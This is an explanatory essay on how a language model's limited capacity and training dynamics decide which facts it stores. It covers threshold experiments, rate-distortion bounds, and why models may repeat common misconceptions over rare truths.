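In a small model, a bit of capacity is worth more when used for web text than for biographies, so the ideal learner uses all its capacity for web text. As the model grows, each additional bit used for web text is worth less, until it is worth no more than a bit used for a biography. Additional capacity then goes to the biographies until the model has stored them all, and after that it goes to web text again.

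The jump is steep because all the facts are equally common, so they reach the threshold together, and because they take up relatively little space. At two bits per parameter, a model at the threshold would need only about 7.5 million more parameters to store the 15 million bits in the biographies.

For small ratios, the condition gives the critical mixing ratio for a model with capacity M:

r_critical ∝ 1 / (p × M^(α+1))

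The lowest frequency at which an individual fact is worth storing, r × p, is likewise proportional to 1 / M^(α+1). In this account, whether a model stores a fact depends on the fact's share of the training text. Longer training repeats the fact more times but doesn't increase its share, which would explain why 3000 exposures made so little difference.

To test the power law, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 people into 100 groups, made some groups much more common than others, and mixed the biographies with web text at a ratio of 0.01. For each model size M, they looked for the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. This threshold was proportional to 1 / M^1.152. From the loss on web text, they estimated an α of about 0.283, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283. Doubling the model's size should then lower the threshold by a factor of 2.4, which is fairly close to the factor of about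 2.2 in the experiment.

They also tested released models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on PopQA, a set of 14,000 factual questions, and estimated each subject's popularity from Wikipedia page views. In each family, larger models reached 60% accuracy at lower levels of popularity, and this threshold fell roughly as a power law in model size. But the exponent differed between families, and page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text.

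Real sources may not show such a clear jump even if the theory is right. Wikipedia contains facts of many kinds and frequencies, so different facts would cross the threshold at different model sizes. The total would then rise gradually.

### Raising the frequency of each fact

The threshold suggests two ways to teach a model more facts without giving them a larger share of the training text.

Random subsampling discards some of the biographies and repeats the rest more often. Gu and colleagues trained 410-million-parameter models on mixtures containing up to 1.28 million people. With the full set, recall stayed near zero even at a ratio of 0.3, which already worsened the model's other abilities more than they considered acceptable. Discarding people gave much better results:

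| Share of people kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 23.53% |
| 50% | 37.46% |
| 56.25% | 39.81% |
| 62.5% | Near zero |

Each accuracy is lower than the share of people kept, so the percentages presumably refer to the full set. In that case, the model that kept a quarter of the people learned about 94% of their attributes. Accuracy fell almost to zero when a model kept slightly too many people.

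The second remedy, compact knowledge mixing, adds very short versions of the same facts. Gu and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each biography. The short version gave only the person's name, birth date and occupation, each after a one-letter label. They kept the total share of biographical text at 10%. Because the short version states the facts in fewer tokens, the same amount of text can repeat them more often.

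When the short versions contained a tenth as many tokens as the original biographies, each fact became about twice as frequent and the model learned four times as many facts. At three tenths, each fact became about three times as frequent and the model learned 20 times as many. Subsampling half of the same biographies gave a fourfold gain. Unlike subsampling, the short versions don't discard anyone, but a developer has to decide which facts to include.

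### Does filler use up capacity or slow down learning?

Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier mixed useful biographies with filler made of other biographies. The filler made up seven eighths of the tokens and usually described 100 million other people. They measured only the knowledge from the useful biographies. In some experiments they also put the same special token at the start of every useful biography as a source tag, much like a website's name at the top of a page.

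The table compares the peak capacity for useful facts with the level after 100 exposures without filler, which was about one bit per parameter.

| Filler | Source tag | Exposures to useful facts | Useful capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | No | 100 | 1/20, or 5% |
| 100 million people | No | 300 | 1/3, or 33% |
| 100 million people | No | 600 | 1/1.5, or 67% |
| 100 million people | No | 1000 | 1/1.3, or 77% |
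| 100 million people | Yes | 100 | 1/2, or 50% |
| 100 million people | Yes | 300 | 100% |
| 1,000 people | No | 100 | 100% |

Highly repetitive filler did not reduce how much other knowledge the model stored, which fits the frequency rule. The attributes of the 1,000 people in the filler contain fewer than 50,000 bits, so a model can store them all and still have nearly all its capacity left.

The result with 100 million filler people doesn't match what an ideal learner would do. Suppose there are 200,000 useful people with 100 exposures each. The filler has seven times as many tokens, so it contains about 140 million biographies, or 1.4 for each filler person. (Allen-Zhu and Li give 0.2, which seems to leave out the factor of seven.) A useful person appears about 70 times as often as a filler person, so an ideal learner would store the useful people first and lose little or nothing to the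 filler.

A lack of space is therefore unlikely to explain the 20-fold loss. The model recovered most of the lost capacity when it saw the useful facts more often, even though filler still made up seven eighths of the text. The source tag also helped greatly without adding capacity or changing how often any fact appeared. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the result as a fall in learning speed. Learning may have slowed because most training steps adjusted the parameters for people the model would hardly ever see again, which interfered with learning about the others. The tag may have helped by letting the model treat the two groups differently.

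Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers add a domain name, such as wikipedia.org, to the start of each training document. The model can learn from the text which names precede facts that recur, so developers don't have to label which sites are reliable or rich in facts. However, the experiment used one tag and two artificial groups of biographies. The web has far more sources, and many mix common facts with material that appears only once.

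Slow learning may also explain some of Gu and colleagues' results. Zucchet and colleagues found that a model starts to recall individual people only after a plateau, which lasts longer when there are more people. At a ratio of 0.3, a run of 32 billion tokens includes each of 1.28 million biographies only about 75 times, so the 410-million-parameter model may not have reached the end of its plateau. Removing some biographies from the training data would then help by shortening the plateau and repeating the remaining ones more often.

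This explanation is less convincing for the 70-million-parameter model, which saw each biography about 3000 times. The biographies also look very different from web text, so they should have been easy to distinguish without a tag. Together with the power law for the threshold, these points make competition for capacity the better explanation for that model. But nobody measured how many bits of capacity the web text took up. The required training also grows so steeply as the ratio falls that a finite run can't show whether a model will never store a fact or would store it much later.

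### From grammar to rare facts

In the experiments in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), some people appeared much more often than others, so no single threshold applied to everyone. The paper explains the order in which models learn facts by treating a trained model as part of a compressed file. The file has two parts, a description of the model and the text encoded with that model's predictions. A longer description makes the encoded text shorter.

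The Kolmogorov structure function gives the shortest possible second part for each limit on the length of the first:

h(a) = the smallest −log2 P(text) among models that take at most a bits to describe

With a low storage limit, the best model captures patterns that recur in nearly every sentence, such as grammar. A higher limit leaves room for common facts, and a still higher one for rare facts. Beyond that, only random detail is left to store, such as which of several equivalent wordings a writer chose.

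Nobody can compute this function for real text, so Pan and colleagues analyse a simplified source of sentences with separate parts for syntax and knowledge. The knowledge part tends to repeat facts that have already come up often, but it also keeps introducing new ones. This produces a few very common facts and many rare ones. They prove that an ideal predictor's avoidable loss after N sentences is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most about

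K / N^(1−d) + S / N

K and S are constants for knowledge and syntax, and d is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how readily new facts appear. If d is 0.5, quadrupling the text halves the knowledge term and quarters the syntax term. So the predictor learns syntax faster, because new facts keep appearing after the grammar has become familiar.

To test the effect of model size, researchers trained models on invented biographies and divided the people into four groups by how often they appeared in the training data. As the models got larger, the loss fell first for the most common group and later for the rarer ones. Even with sufficient training, small models could not learn facts below a certain frequency and gave wrong answers about them.

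### Storing every fact imperfectly

When all facts are equally common, the frequency rule doesn't determine what a model leaves out. An ideal learner could store half of the facts completely or half of the information in every fact, with the same average loss. The number of wrong answers may be quite different, though, as a bound published in September 2026 helps to show.

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider N possible questions, each with K equally likely answers. A model sees the answers to M of them during training, has B bits of memory, and then has to answer questions drawn from all N. Its error rate, E, satisfies

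E ≥ (M / N) × D(B / M) + (1 − M / N) × (1 − 1 / K)

The last term covers questions whose answers the model never saw, where it can only guess. D(B / M) is the lowest possible error rate on the questions it did see, given B / M bits for each. It comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect compression. An error rate of D requires at least

log2 K − h(D) − D × log2(K − 1)

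bits per fact, where h(D) = −D log2 D − (1 − D) log2(1 − D).

With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact. If the model has only half of that, the formula allows an error rate as low as about 26%. A model that used the same memory to store half of the facts perfectly and guessed the rest would get 45% wrong. Both would have an average loss of 1.66 bits per fact. Two models with the same loss and the same measured number of bits can therefore answer very different numbers of questions correctly.

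The lower error rate requires an efficient code that combines many facts. Wang, Xu and Guo prove that such codes exist for large numbers of facts, but training may not find them.

A model with selective memory can ignore some facts, so learning about additional facts never has to increase its overall error rate. Under forced compression, all the facts share the memory, and each new fact leaves fewer bits for the others.

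One test for this effect used LoRA adapters of different sizes to teach Qwen3-8B random facts. Errors on the taught facts increased with the number of facts, and adapters with more parameters could be taught more facts before errors rose. Forced compression would produce this pattern, but so would a model that stores some facts and omits others, because it would also recall a smaller share of a longer list. The result therefore confirms that capacity is limited but doesn't show how the model divides its memory.

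The bound is generous in one respect, because it doesn't count the memory needed to record which questions the model has seen. If it has to store this as well, identifying M questions out of N takes about

log2 (N choose M)

bits. A similar cost arises in Allen-Zhu and Li's filler experiment, where a model without a source tag has to recognise which names belong to useful people. For 200,000 useful names among 100 million others, this takes about 10 bits per useful person. The tag makes most of this information unnecessary. But 10 bits are few compared with the 47.6 bits in each person's attributes, so this can't account for a 20-fold loss of capacity.

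### Rules and facts in the same memory

A rule can save space by replacing many separate facts, but storing the rule also takes space. In October 2026, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, divided the information a model holds about its training data into three parts:

total information = rules + atomic facts + excess memorization

Atomic facts are those that the rules don't imply. For example, "Alice's father is Bob" and "Bob's mother is Carol" are atomic facts. Together with a rule, they imply that Carol is Alice's grandmother. Excess memorization is information about which true facts happened to appear in the training data. It adds nothing about the world, since the rules and atomic facts already determine everything that is true.

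Xu and colleagues use this division to show how limited memory causes false beliefs. They consider a model that accepts every true atomic fact but may also accept some false claims. Let q be the share of false claims that it accepts. If there are n atomic facts, and true claims are a very small fraction of all possible claims, then

bits for rules + bits for excess memorization + n × log2(1 / q) ≤ total bits

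For example, suppose a model has 12,000 bits for 1,000 atomic facts and no excess memorization. If the rules take 2,000 bits, it has 10 bits per fact and must accept at least one in every 1,024 false claims. If the rules take 4,000 bits, it has 8 bits per fact and must accept at least one in every 256. With fewer bits per fact, the model in this example still remembers every true fact but gets worse at rejecting false claims.

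In one experiment, small transformers were trained on three-token facts. The number of rules was 16, 256 or 6,400, while the numbers of atomic and rule-based facts in the training data stayed the same. Models with more rules to learn generally accepted more false atomic facts than models of the same size with fewer rules. The problem was smaller in larger models.

This is consistent with the idea that a shared rule saves storage by covering many facts. In their main comparison, the training data contained 24,704 atomic facts and the same number of facts that followed from rules. With 16 rules, each rule covered about 1,500 training facts, and with 6,400 it covered about four. Storing a rule saves much less when it covers so few facts. But rules with only four examples may also be harder to learn, and the experiment didn't measure how many bits the models used for rules and facts. Xu and colleagues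 note that their bounds don't determine how training divides a model's capacity.

### Where training departs from the ideal

An ideal learner can ignore facts that are not worth storing. In the example of 100 facts, removing the 60 rarest from the training data would not change how well it learned the 40 most common. A trained model may not be able to ignore the rare facts as easily.

*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) reports that trained models are less accurate than their capacity allows whenever the facts in the training data contain more information than the models can hold. The shortfall is greater when some facts are much more common than others. Training on too many facts can therefore reduce the total a model learns, as well as forcing it to leave some out.

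One study's remedy is to prune the training data, using only the training loss to choose what to keep. This limits the number of facts and makes their frequencies more equal. According to Pulse Augur's *Apple research*, a machine-written summary of the study, a GPT-2 Small model trained this way memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities as one with standard training, matching a model ten times its size.

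Pruning and subsampling both leave out some facts on purpose so that the model can learn the others. Making the frequencies of facts more equal may increase the number of different facts a model knows, but the frequency rule minimises loss on the original text, where common facts matter more. A developer who wants broad factual coverage may therefore prefer a different selection of facts than a developer who wants the lowest loss on that text.

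Another difference is that an ideal learner uses the frequencies in the whole dataset, while a real model is trained on the facts in sequence. It learns each one through small adjustments, which later training may partly undo. Gu and colleagues explain their thresholds with a theory that assumes training has already found the best use of the available capacity, so it can't be used to predict how many exposures a fact needs or whether an ordinary training run is long enough.

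A model may therefore lack rare facts even when it has plenty of room, as in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments and the comparison of Muon and Adam. Limited capacity and slow learning both affect the rarest facts first, so researchers can't tell the cause from the order in which facts go missing. They could test for it by replacing some common facts with repetitions of other common facts, while keeping the length of training and the number of exposures to each rare fact the same. If the model was full, it should store more of the rare facts in the freed space. If it had not learned them yet, its recall of them should change much less.

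## Does limited capacity make a model lose rare truths before common misconceptions?

People often repeat a false claim more than they correct it. Training lowers a model's loss on what people write, whether or not it is true, and a model with limited capacity should store the most frequent material first. A small model therefore seems likely to store popular misconceptions and run out of room for their corrections and for the many truths that appear on only a few pages.

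Lin, Hilton and Evans described part of this problem in *TruthfulQA* (2021). They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability under the model's training text. They expect larger models to produce more of these falsehoods because larger models predict that text better. According to the capacity argument, a model may also not have stored the truth at all, in which case no prompt could bring it out.

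### One question with 1,024 possible answers

Suppose a question has 1,024 equally plausible answers. Of the texts that answer it, 80% give the same misconception and 20% give the truth. Storing either answer takes log2 1,024 = 10 bits.

A model that has stored neither gives every answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, so its loss is 10 bits each time a text answers the question. If it stores the misconception, it can give that answer a probability of 80% and divide the other 20% equally among the remaining 1,023. Its loss is then 0.32 bits on texts with the misconception and 12.32 bits on texts with the truth, which averages to

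0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 12.32 ≈ 2.72 bits

| What the model stores | Capacity used | Average loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answer | 0 bits | 10.00 bits | – |
| The truth only | 10 bits | 8.72 bits | 1.28 bits |
| The misconception only | 10 bits | 2.72 bits | 7.28 bits |
| Both answers | 20 bits | 0.72 bits | 9.28 bits |

Storing the misconception uses 10 bits of capacity and saves about 7.3 bits per occurrence, or 0.73 per bit of capacity. Storing the truth as well uses another 10 bits but saves only 2.0 more per occurrence, or 0.20 per bit of capacity.

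What an ideal learner stores depends on how much it would save by using one more bit for something else. If that saving is above 0.73, the learner stores neither answer, and if it is below 0.20, the learner stores both. Between those values, it stores only the falsehood. The truth then has a probability of about 1 in 5,100, a fifth of what it would be if the model had learned nothing about the question.

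These savings are per occurrence, so storing an answer saves more in total when its question comes up more often. If the total saving required to store an answer is fixed, the question has to come up 3.6 times as often for the truth to be worth storing as for the misconception. The required saving can also be lower in a larger model. If it falls with model size as steeply as the frequency threshold for storing a fact did in an experiment by Gu and colleagues, a model about three times as large as one that just manages to store the misconception would store the truth too.

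| Texts giving the misconception | Saving per bit, misconception | Saving per bit, truth | Increase in model size needed to add the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.20 | 3 times |
| 95% | 0.92 | 0.05 | 13 times |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.01 | 54 times |

The argument is therefore strongest for questions where the misconception is much more common than the truth. If the misconception appears in less than about 55% of the texts, an ideal learner never stores only the misconception, however scarce its capacity.

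Famous misconceptions probably fall outside the range. If 10,000 texts answer the question and 2,000 of them give the true answer, that answer is still more common than many facts in an encyclopedia, so a large model has probably stored both answers. The range matters more for obscure questions, such as when a small museum was founded, if a dozen websites have copied the wrong date and only two pages give the right one.

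### A larger model can still give the wrong answer

A model with ample capacity stores both answers but still gives the misconception a probability of 80%, because that split matches the texts and any other would raise the loss. If the software always picks the most likely answer, the model will repeat the misconception however large it is. If the software samples from the probabilities, the model will give the true answer one time in five.

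Storing the truth still matters, because the context can make the model more likely to give it as the answer. Suppose the texts containing the truth all come from medical journals and those containing the misconception come from general websites. A model that recognises which kind of text it is reading can predict the answer found in that kind, which removes the last 0.72 bits of loss. Recognising journals helps with many questions, so it is probably worth the capacity it takes. A prompt in the style of a journal could then bring out the truth, as could further training that favours journal-style answers. Neither would work if the model had stored only the misconception.

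However, recognising the source doesn't make the truth more valuable to store. A model that expects a journal to give a different answer, but doesn't know which one, loses about 10 bits on a fifth of the texts, so storing the truth would still save an average of 2.0 bits per text.

### Misconceptions take up little room

Misconceptions don't use enough capacity to crowd out many truths. Storing 10,000 of them at 50 bits each would take 500,000 bits. At two bits per parameter, that is 250,000 parameters, or less than 0.004% of a model with 7 billion parameters.

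Forgetting all common misconceptions would make room for about 10,000 truths of the same length, while Wikidata contains more than a billion statements. Rare truths compete for space with everything that occurs more often, including grammar, stock phrases, computer code and well-known facts. A model trained on text with no misconceptions would still leave out most rare truths.

Removing a misconception from the training text also doesn't make its correction more worth storing. In the example, deleting the false 80% leaves the truth with the same number of occurrences, so each bit used to store it still saves 0.20 bits per original occurrence. But after the deletion, a model that has stored the truth will give it nearly all of the probability, and one that hasn't will guess instead of repeating the misconception. Replacing the false answers with correct ones would make the truth more worth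 storing, because it would occur five times as often.

### When the truth costs less to store

So far, each answer has taken 10 bits of its own. Some truths take much less because they follow from a rule that also answers other questions. Suppose that a 100-bit rule gives the right answer to many equally common questions, and that 80% of the texts on each question repeat a misconception specific to that question. Once a model has stored the misconceptions, the rule saves another 2.0 bits per text on average. If the rule covers at least 37 questions, an ideal learner that has reason to store the misconceptions also has reason to store the rule.

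False claims can share rules too. Astrology, for instance, generates many predictions from a few principles. We would therefore expect truth to have an advantage over unrelated errors but not over a consistent false system. Krestnikov tested this with mathematics in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), a single-author preprint. Krestnikov has since revised it and withdrawn several claims from the first version.

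### Correct and incorrect mathematics in equal amounts

Krestnikov's main training text contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version, a program inserts a random error into each incorrect solution. In another, all incorrect solutions to the same type of problem follow a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

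Checking whether a trained model gives the correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one is a biased test when the errors are random. The program could have produced 12 different wrong solutions to a typical problem. A model that has learned only that half of all solutions are correct might give the correct one 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution would then be 12 times as likely as any single wrong one, even though the model gives correct and incorrect solutions the same total probability.

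Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions the program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong))

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text has a share of exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the errors can take. The table compares this measure with the biased one, which counts only the error that appeared in training.

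| Parameters | Random errors, all possible errors counted | Random errors, only the actual error counted | One false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

A model with 86 million parameters gives the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors. The figure was 59.4% on a second set of problems, where each appears with either a correct or an incorrect solution. The biased measure made the preference look about three times as large.

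The low shares for smaller models don't show that they favour errors, because small models spread some probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect with models trained only on correct solutions to related problems. Their share of correct solutions should have been 100%, but it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and only 64.1% at 3.5 million. So there is no evidence of a preference below 86 million parameters on the main problems, though one appeared from 12 million on the second set.

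The capacity argument doesn't predict the extra nine points. Half of the solutions are correct, so a share of 50% gives the lowest loss whether or not a model has room to memorise the individual errors. Something in training moves the larger models slightly away from the frequencies in the text, and the experiments don't show what it is.

Models answer correctly more often when the errors in their training data are random than when those errors follow a false rule. When the software always chose the most likely next token, 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while those trained with a false rule solved 35.5%. Random errors divide their half of the probability among many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most likely one without having much more than half.

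The preference also held when errors were more common. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one had a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

### False rules that a model can learn

Krestnikov's models showed no preference, at any size, for the correct solution over one that followed a single consistent false rule. The shares in the table are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to have a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

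The exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. Against this rule, the correct solution had 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference, and consistency alone doesn't decide whether a false rule can compete with the truth.

Another experiment varied how predictable the error was. The program got a wrong product by adding one of ten fixed numbers to the right one. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which to add, so a model could learn to predict the error. Krestnikov compared this with random errors and a single false rule in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, using new problems:

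| How the program chose the error | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| One false rule | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| By a visible digit | 43.1% to 44.7% |

The share was close to 50% when the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn. This suggests that training favours the truth less when a model can predict the error.

At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65.1% of the probability compared with only the error that the digit selected, so the result doesn't show that the models favoured the learnable errors over the truth. The total fell below 50% because the models also gave some probability to other wrong answers. They may have been less sure of the arithmetic, since Krestnikov didn't train the different versions on the same problems.

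### The withdrawn claims about compression

The first version of the preprint argued that models prefer the truth because it is easier to compress than error. If so, the preference should grow as the false system becomes more complicated. Krestnikov had seemed to find this by training models on a mixture of false rules. With one false rule, the models preferred the correct solution in 47% of comparisons with a single wrong solution, and with ten they preferred it in 90%.

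The summed share removes this effect. It was 47.9% with one rule and 38.7% with ten, so the apparent rise came from dividing the same probability among more wrong answers. In a second test, a false rule used a table of 1 to 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, the biased measure rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew, while the summed share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

Krestnikov has therefore withdrawn the claim that the preference depends on the length of the false system's description. The revised version also drops the claims that the effect occurs at every model size and that models favour consistent errors over the truth. It still presents compression as the idea behind the experiments, but does not claim that they show it to be a mechanism.

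### From mathematics to isolated facts

The preference for correct mathematics may not extend to isolated facts. A model can work out many correct solutions from the same rule of algebra, but no such rule gives the year a museum opened. Storing the true year takes about as many bits as storing a false one, so limited capacity gives the model no reason to favor the true one.

A misconception also differs from a random error because people repeat the same false answer. That makes it closer to Krestnikov's single false rule, which training didn't filter out. In a test with Wikipedia paragraphs, half of the text applied the same false substitutions throughout, such as "Japan" for every "France". The trained models gave the true paragraph a higher probability in only 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons.

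Krestnikov couldn't measure whether models prefer true facts to random false ones. A name in a Wikipedia paragraph had about 2,800 possible replacements, and even an 86-million-parameter model trained only on true paragraphs assigned the true version just 5.6% of the total probability. The rest went to text that had never appeared in training, so the summed share could not show a preference.

### What fills the gap when a fact is missing?

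A model that hasn't stored a fact may still accept a false answer with full confidence. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies the best way to judge whether claims are true when there is too little memory to record every fact exactly.

They consider a list of true facts scattered at random among a much larger number of plausible claims. The model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, and the usual logarithmic loss penalises low confidence in true facts and high confidence in false claims. Guo and Li prove that, as true facts become a vanishing share of all claims, one solution makes the best use of the memory:

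- Every true fact gets the same high confidence.
- A fraction q of the false claims gets exactly that confidence too.
- All other false claims get a confidence of zero.

If the model has b bits for each fact, q is 2^(−b). Xu and colleagues' later bound, which divides memory between rules and facts, has the same form.

If a model stored 10 bits per fact, a question with 1,024 possible answers would have about one false answer that the model couldn't distinguish from the true one. With 5 bits, there would be about 32.

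This result is easier to understand if we imagine that the model stores a 10-bit fingerprint calculated from each fact instead of the fact itself. Every true fact matches its own fingerprint, so the model recognises them all. A false claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching by accident, and when it does, the model cannot distinguish it from a true one.

Raising the confidence threshold for accepting a claim therefore doesn't help, because a threshold high enough to exclude these false claims would also exclude the facts. The model can do better only if it uses its memory differently. A second theorem in the same work covers models that may also reject some true facts. It implies that, with an average of 10 bits per fact, a model recognising only half of the facts could accept as few as one in 4 million false claims, because recognising fewer facts leaves more memory to check each one.

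To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. In a model with one parameter per string, some false strings got as much confidence as the true ones. The models' confidence scores required about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Guo and Li estimate that the models held close to two bits per parameter, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li. They also used LoRA to teach Qwen3.5-2B 10,000 book numbers or invented IDs, and the excess over the minimum was 14% to 22%.

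The theorem depends on assumptions that don't hold in ordinary training. It assumes that the facts have no pattern, that every claim not on the list is false, and that the model learns from examples marked true or false. Ordinary text has no such marks, and misconceptions appear in it as plain statements. The theorem also gives all facts equal weight, so it doesn't cover the choice between common and rare ones.

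The false claims in the theorem are accidental matches that need not appear in the training data, so the theorem better explains why a model invents a plausible detail than why it repeats a popular error.

### Why larger models did worse on misconceptions in 2021

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?", that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They measured truthfulness as the percentage of answers that avoid stating anything false, so "no comment" counts as truthful.

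The best result came from the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) when given a prompt encouraging it to be truthful. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models in the same family were usually less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

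Part of this pattern could have come from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which left 437, and then wrote 380 more without testing them. But GPT-Neo/J, which they hadn't used to choose the questions, showed the same trend. They also turned questions into ordinary trivia or common-sense questions by changing one to three words. Larger models did better on these, so the wording and form of the original questions don't explain the decline.

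The worked example offers one possible reason. A very small model has stored neither the misconception nor the truth, so it gives a vague answer. A somewhat larger one has stored the misconception, which lowers the probability of the true answer. A still larger one may store both but still be more likely to produce the misconception. The results fit this sequence but don't confirm it, because Lin and colleagues didn't measure what the models had stored.

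Changing the prompt greatly affected the truthfulness of the largest GPT-3 model but had no significant effect on the percentage of its answers that were both true and informative. The prompts that made it more truthful seem mainly to have replaced false answers with noncommittal ones. This could mean that the model had not stored the true answers, or only that the prompts failed to bring them out.

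### Newer models and post-training

The decline with size in 2021 was found in models trained mainly to predict text. Lin and colleagues suggested that training with other objectives would help more than making models larger. In an appendix, they report better results for several models released soon afterwards, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, and WebGPT, which could also search the web. The best of these models still scored far below humans.

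Comparable scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) gives both Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-v3 a score of 0.61 on the TruthfulQA questions. These scores combine accuracy with conciseness and factual consistency, so they don't mean that 61% of the answers were truthful, and they can't be compared with the 58% from 2021. Both models are also now well behind the leading ones. A high score today would be hard to interpret too, because the questions and answers have been public for five years and may be in the models' training data.

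If a model has already stored the truth, a little post-training can correct a misconception. The model doesn't have to learn each correction separately, because a general tendency to answer like a reliable source can apply to thousands of questions. If the truth is missing, post-training has to add it or train the model to say that it doesn't know.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can also make errors more confident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares five models before and after instruction tuning on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Mistral-7B's high-confidence errors rose from 97 to 1,366, or from about 1% to about 10% of all its errors, and its accuracy fell from 52.3% to 41.6%. The number of parameters didn't change, so size can't explain these results. However, most of the questions don't have a popular wrong answer.

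### Surprising truths during pretraining

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested copies of OLMo 3 models saved at different points in pre-training. Each prompt began with obviously true and obviously false claims, labelled as such. The model then had to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.

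During training, the models' ability to tell what is true from what sounds true rose and fell between saved copies, so a later copy could be worse than an earlier one. Larger models in the study were generally more stable, but their scores still swung suddenly on harder tasks. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady.

Wen and colleagues suggest that general skills compete with simpler patterns for limited capacity, and that which of them wins depends on recent training data. In one arithmetic test, after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped from 81% to zero and returned to almost 82% within about 40 billion tokens. Such fast swings make it doubtful that the models were losing and relearning the knowledge itself. It seems more likely that they kept both ways of responding and that small changes in training affected which one the prompt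 brought out. The researchers didn't report how often each truth or misconception appeared in the training text, so the results can't show whether the models lost rare truths first.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary a model's capacity while setting a rare truth against a frequent falsehood. The closest is one of Krestnikov's tests with a single false rule. When the rule accounted for 60% of solutions, models gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of comparisons, and when it accounted for 80%, they did so in 90%. This confirms that models favor the more frequent answer when the error is consistent. But all of these models had 3.5 million parameters, so the test can't show whether a smaller model would keep only the falsehood or a larger one would store both.

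*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) also comes close, using isolated facts instead of mathematics. It further trained a language model on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two conflicting versions. For comparison, it trained the same model on a dataset with one version of each conflicting pair removed. This isolates the effect of a contradiction but doesn't show how the outcome depends on the model's size or on how often each version appears.
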